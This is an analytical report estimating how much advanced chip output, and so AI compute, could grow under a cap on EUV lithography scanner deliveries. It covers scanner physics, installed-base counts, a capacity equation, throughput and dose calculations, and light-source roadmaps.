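# How far leading-edge chip output can grow without new EUV lithography machines

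## What an EUV scanner does and what a stop on deliveries would freeze

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on advanced processors and memory chips. An EUV scanner projects a chip pattern onto a silicon wafer using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV scanner. According to Anthony Yen of ASML in *EUV lithography*, high-volume production began in 2019, on the 7 nm generation of logic chips. The processors that train and run large AI models now depend on EUV lithography.

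Only one company supplies EUV scanners, so people who want to slow the growth of AI computing often propose stopping or rationing deliveries. A stop would freeze the number of machines, but chipmakers could still increase output by getting more chips out of the scanners they already own. How much more they could get depends on what happens to a wafer inside the machine.

### One wafer through one layer

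A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a fab (a chip factory) builds each layer by much the same cycle. ASML's annual report for 2025 divides the cycle into seven steps. First the fab deposits a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer. Next it coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The third step is lithography, when the wafer enters the scanner.

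The scanner first measures the wafer so that the new pattern will line up with the ones below it. Engineers call the misalignment between layers overlay, and the tolerance is about 0.9 nm between one machine and another on the newest model in volume use. Measuring adds little time because the scanner measures one wafer while it exposes another, as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* page explains.

The scanner then exposes the wafer. Light reflects off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and a set of mirrors shrinks the image and projects it onto the resist. The image covers at most 26 by 33 mm of a wafer 300 mm across, so the scanner sweeps the pattern over one area, called a field, and then steps to the next. ASML's throughput specification assumes 96 fields per wafer. At 220 wafers an hour, that leaves about 16 seconds per wafer, or 0.17 seconds per field, including the moves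 between fields. A wafer pass is one trip through the scanner, which exposes the whole wafer once.

After the scanner exposes the wafer, the fab bakes it and develops the resist, which fixes the pattern. Reactive gases then etch away the unwanted film. The fab also bombards some layers with ions to tune the semiconductor's electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and repeats the process for the next layer. ASML says it can take up to six months to turn a bare wafer into finished chips.

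Almost every material, including glass, absorbs EUV light, so the scanner can't use lenses and the mask has to be reflective. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes mirrors built from more than 100 layers of material. Larry Melvin, an engineer at the design-software company Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering in *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* that a scanner has six mirrors and that each absorbs roughly 40% of the light. That would leave about 5% (0.6 multiplied by itself six times). Because so little light reaches the wafer, exposure time depends heavily on the dose, which is the light energy per unit area that the resist needs, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). A resist that needs a higher dose takes longer to expose on each field, unless the scanner has light to spare.

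### Why some layers need EUV and most do not

The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus, and k₁ covers everything else about the process. ASML's standard EUV scanners, the NXE models, have an NA of 0.33 and print features of 13 nm, which puts k₁ at about 0.32. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses light of 193 nm or longer. At the same k₁, 193 nm light would need an NA of about 4.7 to print 13 nm features, and no lens working through water gets much past 1.4. A fab can still make fine features with DUV by splitting one layer over several exposures, but this takes more masks and process steps.

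Fabs therefore save EUV for the layers with the finest detail. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, said in a March 2026 podcast interview that a wafer on a leading 3 nm process goes through about 70 layers of lithography, about 20 of them with EUV. DUV scanners print the other 50 or so. (A name such as "3 nm" refers to a generation of manufacturing process, called a node, and is no longer a measurement of anything on the chip.) An EUV layer normally takes one wafer pass, but it takes two or more if its detail is too fine for a single exposure.

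ASML's second family of EUV scanners, the EXE models, has an NA of 0.55. The industry calls these High-NA and the NXE models Low-NA. By the same formula, High-NA machines have a resolution of about 8 nm, so they can print in one pass some layers that need several on an NXE. They are still rare. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* counts ten running at four customers in 2026, with three more on the way.

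### The parts that set the pace

Five parts of the scanner matter for how many wafers it can expose:

- The light source fires a laser at droplets of tin, which turn into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes it in San Diego.
- The collector is the large mirror that gathers this light and directs it into the rest of the machine. The more it reflects, the more light arrives.
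- The optics are the mirrors that shape the light and carry the image from mask to wafer. The German company Zeiss is the main supplier.
- The mask stage (ASML calls it the reticle stage) moves the mask back and forth during each sweep.
- The wafer stage moves the wafer in step with the mask, and then on to the next field.

The source, collector and optics determine how quickly a field receives its dose. The two stages determine how fast the machine can sweep and how much time it loses between fields. Improving only one side soon stops helping because the other becomes the limit. For example, a scanner with a brighter source but slow stages has light it cannot use. ASML improved both sides for its latest production model, the NXE:3800E. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* page attributes the higher speed to a stronger source, faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler, the robot that loads and unloads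 wafers.

These parts are separate modules, and ASML can replace some of them on a machine that already stands in a fab.

### Models and ratings

ASML gives each model a rated throughput, the number of wafers per hour it should expose under standard conditions. The ratings below come from the roadmap in *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), presented at an industry conference.

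| Model | Year | Rated throughput (wafers per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | first batch orders in 2016 | 112 |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 135 |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 160 |
| NXE:3800E | end of 2023 | 220 |

Older documents often show higher throughput for the first two models because ASML used to rate its scanners at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and later moved to 30. The same machine exposes fewer wafers per hour at the higher dose, so early and late ratings are comparable only if they use the same dose. The 3400C's rating of 135 wafers per hour appears to be for 30 mJ/cm². ASML says the 3600D is 15 to 20% more productive than the 3400C at that dose, and the 3600D's 160 is 18.5% more than 135. The dose used for the 3400B's rating of 112 is less certain.

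Throughput also keeps rising after a model's launch. The 3800E reached its full specification of 220 wafers per hour only in 2025. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the finance chief, Roger Dassen, put its current throughput at 230 and said a new model, the 3800F, would follow in 2027 with 260.

### How many scanners there are, and whose

Shipment records give one estimate of the installed base, meaning all EUV scanners at customers' sites. Maas and colleagues counted 190 machines of the 3400B, 3400C and 3600D models shipped by the end of March 2023, including 27 before 2019 and 54 in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* adds 44 EUV systems for 2024 and 48 for 2025. Neither source covers the last nine months of 2023. If ASML shipped 45 machines in those months, as it did in the same months of 2022, the total had reached about 327 by the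 end of 2025.

Patel's estimate in March 2026 was lower, at "250 to 300". TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's most advanced logic chips, is the largest owner of EUV scanners. *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC had 130 of them in mid-2024, or 56% of the world's total. That implies about 232 machines in all, while the shipment records suggest more than 250. The gap of about 10% is reasonable for numbers of this kind, and machines that had left ASML but were not yet running might explain part of it. With about 65 more due to ship during 2026, the fleet will probably number between 315 and 390 at the end of the year.

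Five companies run EUV in high-volume production. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Doubling EUV Fleet by 2027* (2025) ranks them by fleet size at the end of 2024, from largest to smallest, as TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. The last two make memory, which AI processors also need in large amounts, and Samsung makes both memory and logic. SK hynix had only about 20 scanners in September 2025, some of them for research. Tom's Hardware thinks TSMC had about 200 by then, though if TSMC's share of all scanners shipped had stayed at 56%, it would have had about 183 at the end of that year. A sixth company, Rapidus of Japan, has installed a 3800E and plans volume production in 2027.

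### Why proposals to limit AI look to this machine

EUV scanners are far easier to track than the millions of chips they help produce, because there are only a few hundred of them, with one maker and a handful of owners. Each costs $300 million to $400 million, according to Patel, and draws several hundred kilowatts. Maas and colleagues list every existing and announced EUV site in the world on one slide, with 19 entries. Purchases also leave public records. SK hynix disclosed its 2026 order of about 30 scanners, worth $7.9 billion, in a regulatory filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*.

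Writers on AI agreements see chipmaking as a place to enforce limits, but they do not all propose the same rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls control of chipmaking equipment and fabs "the most upstream enforcement point". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that a halt to chip production is feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers, and that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on EUV machines among other measures, including fab inspections and a cap on the number of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let production continue under monitoring, which would cover inputs such as EUV scanners. It also raises a concern about factories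 that applies directly to a frozen scanner fleet: a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw with the capacity to make chips for many years.

Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten instead proposed in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that only organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control should be able to buy ASML's most advanced scanners. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven (2026) shared their concern about AI but replied that only international agreements can set meaningful limits.

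US rules from 2019 already impose a partial stop on deliveries by keeping ASML from selling EUV machines to China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands* (2024). But they are a poor guide to what a worldwide stop would do. None of the 19 sites on the ASML slide is in mainland China, so China had no EUV machines whose output could be raised through faster scanning or longer hours. A worldwide stop would begin with more than 300 machines already working.

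### What the cap covers

A delivery cap is a rule that stops or limits shipments of new EUV scanners but does not apply to those already installed. Under a complete stop, the number of installed scanners can fall as old ones wear out, but it cannot rise. The stop also shuts out new models, which limits capacity more than the number of machines suggests, because one 3800E has nearly the rated throughput of two 3400Bs.

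Owners can still change everything else about the fleet. They can make each scanner faster, by fitting new parts or using resists that need a lower dose, and run it for more hours of the year. They can choose designs and processes that need fewer EUV passes per wafer, and get more usable computing power out of each finished wafer. The cap also sets no retirement date for machines. ASML reports that about 95% of the lithography systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use.

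Owners can also change what their scanners print, and a fab that switches from phone processors to AI processors makes more AI chips with the same machines. They can sell scanners to one another. ASML's engineers can keep servicing the machines, because a ban on service is a separate and much harsher measure. In 2024 the US government was reportedly pressing the Netherlands to ban servicing of chipmaking machines that Chinese companies had bought before Dutch export controls took effect.

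## From scanner hours to AI compute: the capacity equation

One equation links a fleet of EUV scanners to the AI computing power it can supply:

compute per year = scanners × hours in a year × availability × utilization × effective throughput ÷ passes per wafer × usable compute per wafer

A delivery cap holds down the number of scanners, and a year always has 8,760 hours. Owners can improve the other five factors:

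- Availability is the share of all hours in which a scanner is fit to run production.
- Utilization is the share of those available hours in which it is exposing production wafers.
- Effective throughput is the number of wafers per hour that it exposes in a working fab, with the doses and batch sizes in use there.
- Passes per wafer is the number of times a wafer goes through an EUV scanner before it is finished.
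- Usable compute per wafer is the combined computing power of the working chips from one wafer.

The result is the compute that fabs add in a year, not the total in use. If every factor stayed constant, fabs would add the same amount each year, and the total would keep growing until old chips were retired as fast as new ones arrived.

### Passes, wafers and compute

Multiplying the number of scanners by their hours, availability, utilization and throughput gives wafer passes per year. Dividing that by passes per wafer gives finished wafers, and multiplying by usable compute per wafer gives compute. Passes, wafers and compute can change independently, though people often treat them as the same thing. A scanner that makes 600,000 passes a year can supply 30,000 logic wafers that need 20 passes each, or 120,000 memory wafers that need five. Those 30,000 logic wafers can yield more compute if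 more of their chips work or if the chips are better designed.

The step from wafers to chips has several parts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives this formula:

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A die is one rectangle of silicon cut from the wafer. The "dies per wafer" figure accounts for chips that need more than one die. Die yield is the share of dies that pass testing, typically 50 to 85% at advanced nodes and lower for larger dies. Packaging joins the dies to their memory, and a failure at that stage wastes the dies as well.

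A chip's computing speed depends on the number format it uses. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU, the processor in its newest AI systems, at 35 petaFLOPS (35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for training with 4-bit numbers, but 4 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. According to SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Patel runs, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor in 4-bit and 8-bit formats and 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit. Measured growth in compute per wafer therefore also depends on the format chosen.

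Many finished wafers never become AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, but over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Its detailed methodology puts the logic share at about 10%. Memory and packaging therefore limited AI chip production that year, not EUV capacity for logic. AI's share of advanced logic is rising fast. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift would raise AI's supply of 3 nm wafers by more than 40%, even if TSMC made no more of them.

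### Which hours count

The chip industry has a standard, E10, for recording how a machine's time is used. The industry association SEMI first published it in 1986, according to Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*. The OPC Foundation lists the standard's six states as production, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and nonscheduled time. In the engineering state, the machine works but staff are using it for experiments.

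Fabs still calculate availability in different ways. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* describes four versions, which differ in whether engineering time counts as available and whether nonscheduled time counts at all. Utilization calculations vary too. INFICON's *Improve Fab Cycle Time by Tracking the Right Equipment Reliability Metrics* divides productive time by productive plus standby time, which leaves out engineering time.

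Mixing these definitions inflates the estimate of production hours. Suppose a scanner spends 7,000 hours of the year on production, 500 on standby, 400 on engineering and 860 out of service. If engineering time counts as available, availability is 90.2% (7,900 of 8,760 hours) and utilization is 88.6% (7,000 of 7,900), which together give the correct 7,000 hours. INFICON's definition excludes engineering time, so utilization rises to 93.3% (7,000 of 7,500). Combining that with the same 90.2% availability gives 7,373 hours, 5% too many. Some analysts define utilization differently. Chiam and colleagues measure it against the fab's nominal capacity, so it can exceed 100%, as they expect for TSMC's 3 nm process in late 2026.

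### Patel's estimate: 3.5 scanners per gigawatt

In his March 2026 interview, Patel estimated how many EUV scanners it takes to supply one gigawatt of data centre capacity with Rubin systems. He started with about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM, the working memory. At 20 passes each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. He put the total for all three kinds at roughly 2 million, but didn't give pass counts for the 5 nm and DRAM wafers.

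Arithmetic fills most of that gap. The 5 nm wafers have little effect on the estimate because there are so few of them. At 10 to 20 passes each, they need 60,000 to 120,000 passes in total, which leaves about 800,000 for DRAM, or 4.6 to 4.9 passes per DRAM wafer.

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | Passes per wafer | Passes (millions) | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 | 55% |
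| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 10–20 (assumed) | 0.06–0.12 | 3–6% |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.6–4.9 (implied) | 0.78–0.84 | 39–42% |
| Total | 231,000 | 8.7 (average) | about 2.0 | 100% |

DRAM accounts for nearly three-quarters of the wafers but only about 40% of the passes, so the wafer count is a poor measure of how scanner time is divided.

Patel then assumed that a scanner exposes 75 wafers per hour and is up 90% of the time. Over a year that gives

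8,760 × 0.90 × 75 = 591,300 passes.

Dividing 2 million by 591,300 gives 3.4 scanners, which he rounded to 3.5. Those scanners would supply one additional gigawatt each year.

He also compared the cost of the 3.5 scanners, about $1.2 billion, with that of a gigawatt of data centre, about $50 billion. On these figures, each scanner supports nearly $15 billion of data centre construction a year, and getting 10% more from one machine would support about $1.5 billion more. Owners who could not buy new scanners would therefore have good reason to seek such gains.

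### How solid the inputs are

All of Patel's inputs are estimates, some easier to check than others. His implied figure for DRAM is consistent with ASML's forecast. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that the company expected five EUV exposures for DRAM in 2025. It expected the number to rise to between seven and ten by 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt High-NA scanners. If a gigawatt still needed 170,000 DRAM wafers by then, Patel's answer would rise to 4.0 scanners at seven exposures and 4.9 at ten. But newer DRAM stores more on each wafer, so the number of wafers needed should fall.

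System designers have some choice over how much DRAM to use. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin systems has 12 petabytes of HBM and up to 30 petabytes of ordinary memory attached to its CPUs. HBM is DRAM stacked in layers for speed, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that it takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. With the maximum CPU memory, HBM would therefore use 55 to 62% of the DRAM wafers. Halving the CPU memory would save about a fifth of the DRAM wafers and roughly 8% of all EUV passes.

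The 55,000 wafers at 3 nm are harder to confirm. NVIDIA's specification lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, or 400,000 per gigawatt, so Patel's figure works out to about seven GPUs per wafer. Chiam and colleagues, writing for Patel's firm, calculate that 25% of the 437,000 smartphone wafers at 3 nm in 2026 could instead make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, which implies a similar 6.4 per wafer.

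The geometry of a wafer suggests that a gigawatt needs fewer 3 nm wafers than Patel's 55,000. A Rubin GPU has two main dies, each about as large as a scanner can print, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At Epoch AI's yields of 50 to 85%, one wafer would provide dies for 15 to 25 GPUs, so a gigawatt's GPUs would need only 16,000 to 27,000 wafers. CPUs and network switches also use 3 nm wafers, but they would need at least as many as the GPUs to bring the total to 55,000. If a gigawatt needed half as many 3 nm wafers as Patel estimates, it would need about 2.5 scanners.

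Throughput is the most uncertain input. Patel's 75 wafers per hour is about a third of ASML's rating for its newest production model, a gap that SemiAnalysis attributes to the dose ASML assumes. In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) worked backwards from SK hynix's scanner order to a lower figure. Chen assumed that 20 of the new scanners would process 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, with five EUV layers per wafer. That is 25,000 passes per scanner per month, or about 43 wafers per hour at 80% uptime, and Chen concluded that the real figure was below about 50.

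This method depends heavily on how many scanners SK hynix bought and how it plans to use them. Chen guessed that the order covered about 40 machines and that half would serve this expansion. Tom's Hardware counted about 30, and if half of those served the expansion, they would need to run at 58 wafers per hour. SK hynix may also be buying spare capacity for later. Still, throughput matters for Patel's result, because a gigawatt takes 5.1 scanners at 50 wafers per hour but only 1.2 at ASML's rated 220.

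Patel's calculation also has no separate term for utilization. "Up 90% of the time" describes availability, so he either assumed that scanners expose wafers in every available hour or had already allowed for idle time in the 75 wafers per hour. If the 75 did not allow for idle time, and utilization were 90%, the answer would be 3.8 scanners.

Patel said that, for simplicity, he was ignoring improvements in throughput per tool. His figure of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt therefore describes 2026, although he also used it to forecast 2030. A gigawatt is also a unit of electric power, and the compute it provides depends on the chips. If the next generation of chips did twice as much work per watt with the same amount of silicon, a gigawatt would still need 3.5 scanners, but each scanner would supply twice the compute.

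### What a 10% change does

The table below changes one of Patel's inputs at a time, starting from the unrounded answer of 3.38 scanners per gigawatt. It assumes 15 passes per 5 nm wafer, which leaves 810,000 passes for DRAM.

| Input | Scanners if 10% lower | Scanners if 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Effective throughput (75 wafers per hour) | 3.76 | 3.07 |
| Availability (90%) | 3.76 | 3.07 |
| 3 nm wafers, or passes on each | 3.20 | 3.57 |
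| DRAM wafers, or passes on each | 3.25 | 3.52 |
| 5 nm wafers, or passes on each | 3.37 | 3.40 |

Throughput and availability have the largest effect because they apply to every pass. Wafers at 3 nm account for only 55% of the passes, so using 10% fewer layers on them reduces the number of scanners needed by 5.5%.

Improvements to different factors multiply, because each one applies to output that the others have already raised. If throughput rises by 10%, the scanner makes 110 passes instead of 100. If each wafer also yields 10% more compute, total output rises by 21% rather than 20%. The difference grows with the number of factors, so five gains of 10% raise output by 61% rather than 50%. Five factors that each improve by 3% a year would double output in about five years.

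Availability and utilization can't exceed 100%, so a scanner already available 90% of the time can gain at most 11% from better availability. Effective throughput and compute per wafer have no such fixed limit, and they have more room to grow over many years.

### When a faster scanner makes no difference

The equation is always true, but improving one factor raises output only if the others hold steady. They may not, because each wafer also has to pass through many other machines in the fab. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out that a 5% gain in throughput at one point in a factory need not help the tool that limits the whole line. If etching machines were the limit, for example, a scanner that became 10% faster would spend more time waiting, so its utilization would fall by 9% and the number of passes would stay the same.

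The main limit in 2026 is cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC can't add 3 nm capacity quickly because it has run out of this space. Patel expects EUV scanners to become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029. A cap on scanner deliveries would probably bring that date forward, because chipmakers could keep building cleanrooms and buying every other kind of machine.

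## Light-source power, exposure dose and wafers per hour

Much of the gap between the NXE:3800E's rating of 220 wafers per hour and Patel's figure of 75 comes from how much light the source delivers and how much the resist needs.

### How tin droplets become EUV light

EUV sources use a tin plasma because no lamp or laser can supply EUV light strong enough for chipmaking. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes how a droplet generator melts tin and pushes it through a fine nozzle, while vibrations break the jet into small drops. These merge in flight into droplets about 27 micrometres (µm) across, which cross a near-vacuum at about 80 metres per second. ASML says its latest commercial sources produce 60,000 droplets per second, which at that speed puts them about 1.3 mm apart.

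Two laser pulses hit each droplet. A weak pre-pulse flattens it to a width of about 400 µm, which matches the main beam. The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide (CO₂) laser, then turns the tin into plasma. As *A radiation two-phase flow model for simulating plasma-liquid interactions* (2026) explains, the shape of the flattened droplet affects how much laser energy becomes EUV light and how much tin debris flies off.

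The collector is a curved mirror with the plasma at one focus. It reflects the light to a second focus, where the beam enters the scanner. "Source power" means the EUV power at that point. Hydrogen gas protects the mirror by slowing the fast tin ions, carrying tin vapour away, and reacting with tin on the surface to form a gas that pumps can remove.

According to Fomenkov, source power depends on the power of the CO₂ laser, the share of it that becomes EUV light, the share of that light that the collector gathers, and the share held in reserve to keep the dose steady. *ASML will shoot tin droplets 300,000 times per second* (heise online, 2026) gives the laser's power as up to 40 kilowatts, so a 600-watt source turns only about 1.5% of it into usable EUV light.

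### From dose to wafers per hour

The time that a scanner spends on one wafer has two parts:

time per wafer = overhead + (exposed area × dose ÷ power at the wafer)

The overhead covers moving between fields, alignment and exchanging wafers. The second part of the time per wafer is the exposure. The 96 fields in ASML's rating cover 824 cm², more than the wafer's own 707 cm², because the outermost fields extend past its edge. At 30 mJ/cm², exposing that area takes 24.7 joules.

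ASML doesn't publish the overhead, but it can be estimated from the company's ratings for an older model, the NXE:3400C, at two doses. ASML specifies at least 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and at least 135 at 30 mJ/cm². Those rates correspond to 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 8.2 joules and 5.5 seconds per wafer, so about 1.5 watts reach the wafer. At that power, exposure at 30 mJ/cm² takes 16.5 seconds, which leaves about 10 seconds of overhead.

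The 3400C's source delivers a little over 250 watts, so only about 0.6% of its light reaches the wafer. This is plausible because ten reflections that each lose 40% of the light would leave 0.6%. The light must pass through the illuminator (the optics that shape the beam), then reflect off the mask and six projection mirrors.

The 3800E takes 16.4 seconds per wafer at its rated 220 wafers per hour. Its stages are faster than the 3400C's, so its overhead should be shorter. The table uses an overhead of 6 to 10 seconds, with 8 as the middle value.

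| Assumed overhead | Power at the wafer | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | At 60 mJ/cm² | At 90 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2.4 W | 220 | 135 | 97 |
| 8 seconds | 3.0 W | 220 | 146 | 109 |
| 10 seconds | 3.9 W | 220 | 158 | 124 |

Two rough checks support the middle value. First, if 0.6% of a 500-watt source's power reaches the wafer, as on the 3400C, the overhead is 8.1 seconds. Second, the 3800E launched with a source of about 400 watts, according to Maas and colleagues, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the launch version's throughput as 195 wafers per hour. With an overhead of 8 seconds, cutting the power from 500 to 400 watts lowers throughput from 220 wafers per hour to the same 195.

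*High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, 2024) attributes the 3800E's extra 60 wafers per hour over its predecessor to the stronger light source, whereas ASML describes the new module with faster wafer stages as the key. The 3800E saves about 6.1 seconds per wafer. If the older model's overhead was 10 seconds, like the 3400C's, then by the same method about 4 seconds of the saving came from the source and 2 from faster handling and movement.

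### When more light stops helping

Exposure time depends on the ratio of dose to power, so doubling both leaves throughput unchanged. Extra power shortens the exposure but not the overhead, which the next table keeps at 8 seconds. The table also assumes that the 3800E reaches its rated throughput with 500 watts.

| Source power | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | At 60 mJ/cm² | At 90 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
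| 500 W | 220 | 146 | 109 |
| 1,000 W | 296 | 220 | 175 |
| 1,500 W | 334 | 265 | 220 |
| 2,000 W | 357 | 296 | 252 |

Doubling the power from 500 to 1,000 watts raises throughput by 34% at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and by 61% at 90 mJ/cm². A fab that uses high doses therefore gains more from a brighter source than ASML's ratings suggest. Even with unlimited light, throughput could not exceed 450 wafers per hour, because overhead alone takes 8 seconds per wafer.

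The table is optimistic at low doses because a faster sweep also lengthens the overhead. At 500 watts and 30 mJ/cm², the wafer moves 33 mm in about 87 milliseconds, or 0.38 metres per second. The optics shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of four, so the mask has to move four times as fast, at 1.5 metres per second, and it reverses direction after each field. Patel recalled that the stage accelerates at about nine times gravity. At that rate, each reversal takes at least 34 milliseconds, for a total of 3.3 seconds per wafer.

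Doubling the light would cut exposure from 8.4 to 4.2 seconds, but the mask would move twice as fast and its reversals would take 6.6 seconds. The total saving would be only 0.9 seconds, so throughput would rise to about 233 wafers per hour, rather than the 296 possible if reversals took no longer than before. At 30 mJ/cm², more light would stop helping above roughly 800 watts, because a faster sweep would lose more time in reversals than it saved in exposure. At 60 mJ/cm², the mask moves half as fast for the same power, so the limit rises to about 1,600 watts. Both limits depend on Patel's recollection of the mask stage's acceleration, and a stage that accelerated faster would raise them.

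### How the rating shrinks to 75

Dose alone cannot explain why Patel's figure of 75 wafers per hour is only a third of the 3800E's rating. A layer would need a dose of 144 mJ/cm² to slow a 3800E that much with an overhead of 8 seconds, or between 122 and 179 mJ/cm² across the assumed range of overheads. Doses in public sources are much lower. Fomenkov lists leading experimental resists from 2013 to 2019 that needed 21 to 58 mJ/cm², and Tom's Hardware reports that ASML rates its newest High-NA scanner at a dose of 50 mJ/cm².

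Part of the gap arises because Patel's figure is an average over old and new machines. Shipment records suggest that the fleet at the end of 2025 had roughly 40 scanners of the 3400B model, 60 of the 3400C, 130 of the 3600D and 90 of the 3800E, though the exact split depends on when each model replaced the last. The average rating weighted by those numbers is about 166 wafers per hour, if the 3400B's rating of 112 also applies at 30 mJ/cm².

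The table below starts from there and applies a dose of 60 mJ/cm², with an overhead of 10 seconds for the older models and 8 for the 3800E. It then accounts for two losses of light. ASML's rating is for a clean collector, and a dirty one reflects less. Some masks also carry a pellicle, a thin film that keeps particles off the pattern. Light crosses the pellicle twice, so a film that transmits 90% on each pass transmits 81% in total.

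| Conditions | Average wafers per hour |
|---|---|
| Every scanner a 3800E, at its rating | 220 |
| Estimated mix of models, at 30 mJ/cm² | 166 |
| Same mix at 60 mJ/cm² | 107 |
| With pellicles, and collectors 10% dimmer | 85 |
| Patel's estimate | 75 |

The last step, from 85 to 75 wafers per hour, adds about 6 seconds per wafer, or a little over two minutes for a batch of 25. Changing masks, exposing test wafers and waiting for the next batch could easily take that long. Patel's figure is therefore reasonable for a fleet that averages about 60 mJ/cm². At 90 mJ/cm², the same fleet would average 79 wafers per hour before any losses from pellicles, collectors or waiting, so if Patel is right, the true average dose is probably below 90. The calculation ignores upgrades to older machines, which would raise the starting throughput and leave a larger drop to explain.

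Individual scanners have done much better than 75. Maas and colleagues report that one 3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day in February 2022, and that one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week that June. The weekly record works out to 121 wafers per hour including stops, about three-quarters of the model's rating. According to the formula, that machine's average dose can't have been much above 48 mJ/cm², even if it ran without a break. A well-run scanner can reach this rate on layers with modest doses, but the record is a poor guide to the average.

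Owners of a frozen fleet could recover only some of the difference between 220 and 75 wafers per hour. Better scheduling would reduce the last loss, from 85 to 75. The larger losses, from old machines and high doses, would remain until owners fitted better parts or changed the resist.

### From 250 watts to 1,000

ASML's first prototype scanner, released in 2010, had a one-watt source. Volume production became practical in 2018, when the source reached 250 watts and the scanner could process 125 wafers per hour. ASML specified that throughput at a dose of 20 mJ/cm². By 2022 the company had a 500-watt prototype.

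Reports differ on the light-source power of today's machines. Hummler gives more than 500 watts for the 3800E. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters interview, gives 600 watts as the current level. van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, also gives 600 watts, but for the light sources on High-NA scanners. Most likely, the 3800E reached 220 wafers per hour with about 500 watts, and 600 watts is the highest power in commercial use.

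ASML first ran a source at 1,000 watts in April 2025 and announced the result in February 2026. The new source fires 100,000 droplets per second and hits each with three laser pulses. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* explains that the first pulse flattens the droplet, the second thins it out, and the third, from the CO₂ laser, turns it into plasma. No scanner on sale at the time used this three-pulse method.

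The higher droplet rate could account for the whole increase in power. A 600-watt source with 60,000 droplets per second and a 1,000-watt source with 100,000 both get 10 millijoules of EUV light from each droplet. Van Gerven also credits stronger laser pulses and better shaping of the droplets, which may have been necessary to keep the output per droplet steady at the faster rate.

Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on the source, told Reuters that the test met the same requirements as a customer's machine. He saw a fairly clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000. At 10 millijoules per droplet, those powers would require 150,000 and 200,000 droplets per second. The laser would have to improve too. Jens Brunne of TRUMPF, the German company that makes the CO₂ lasers, says in EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026) that the company has developed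 a more efficient model that could reach the repetition rate needed for 1,000 watts. In the same collection, Tobias Heuermann and colleagues describe 2 µm fibre lasers, which waste less energy as heat and might take EUV power far beyond 1,000 watts. Some start-ups want to replace the tin plasma, but ASML is staying with it and has turned down a particle-accelerator design backed by Elon Musk, according to Shilov (2026) in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*.

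The date for a commercial product is less certain. An ASML executive told Reuters that customers should be able to expose about 330 wafers per hour by the end of the decade. The product roadmap that Tom's Hardware published is slower:

| Planned model | Years | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800F | 2027–28 | at least 260 |
| NXE:4200G | 2030–31 | at least 300 |
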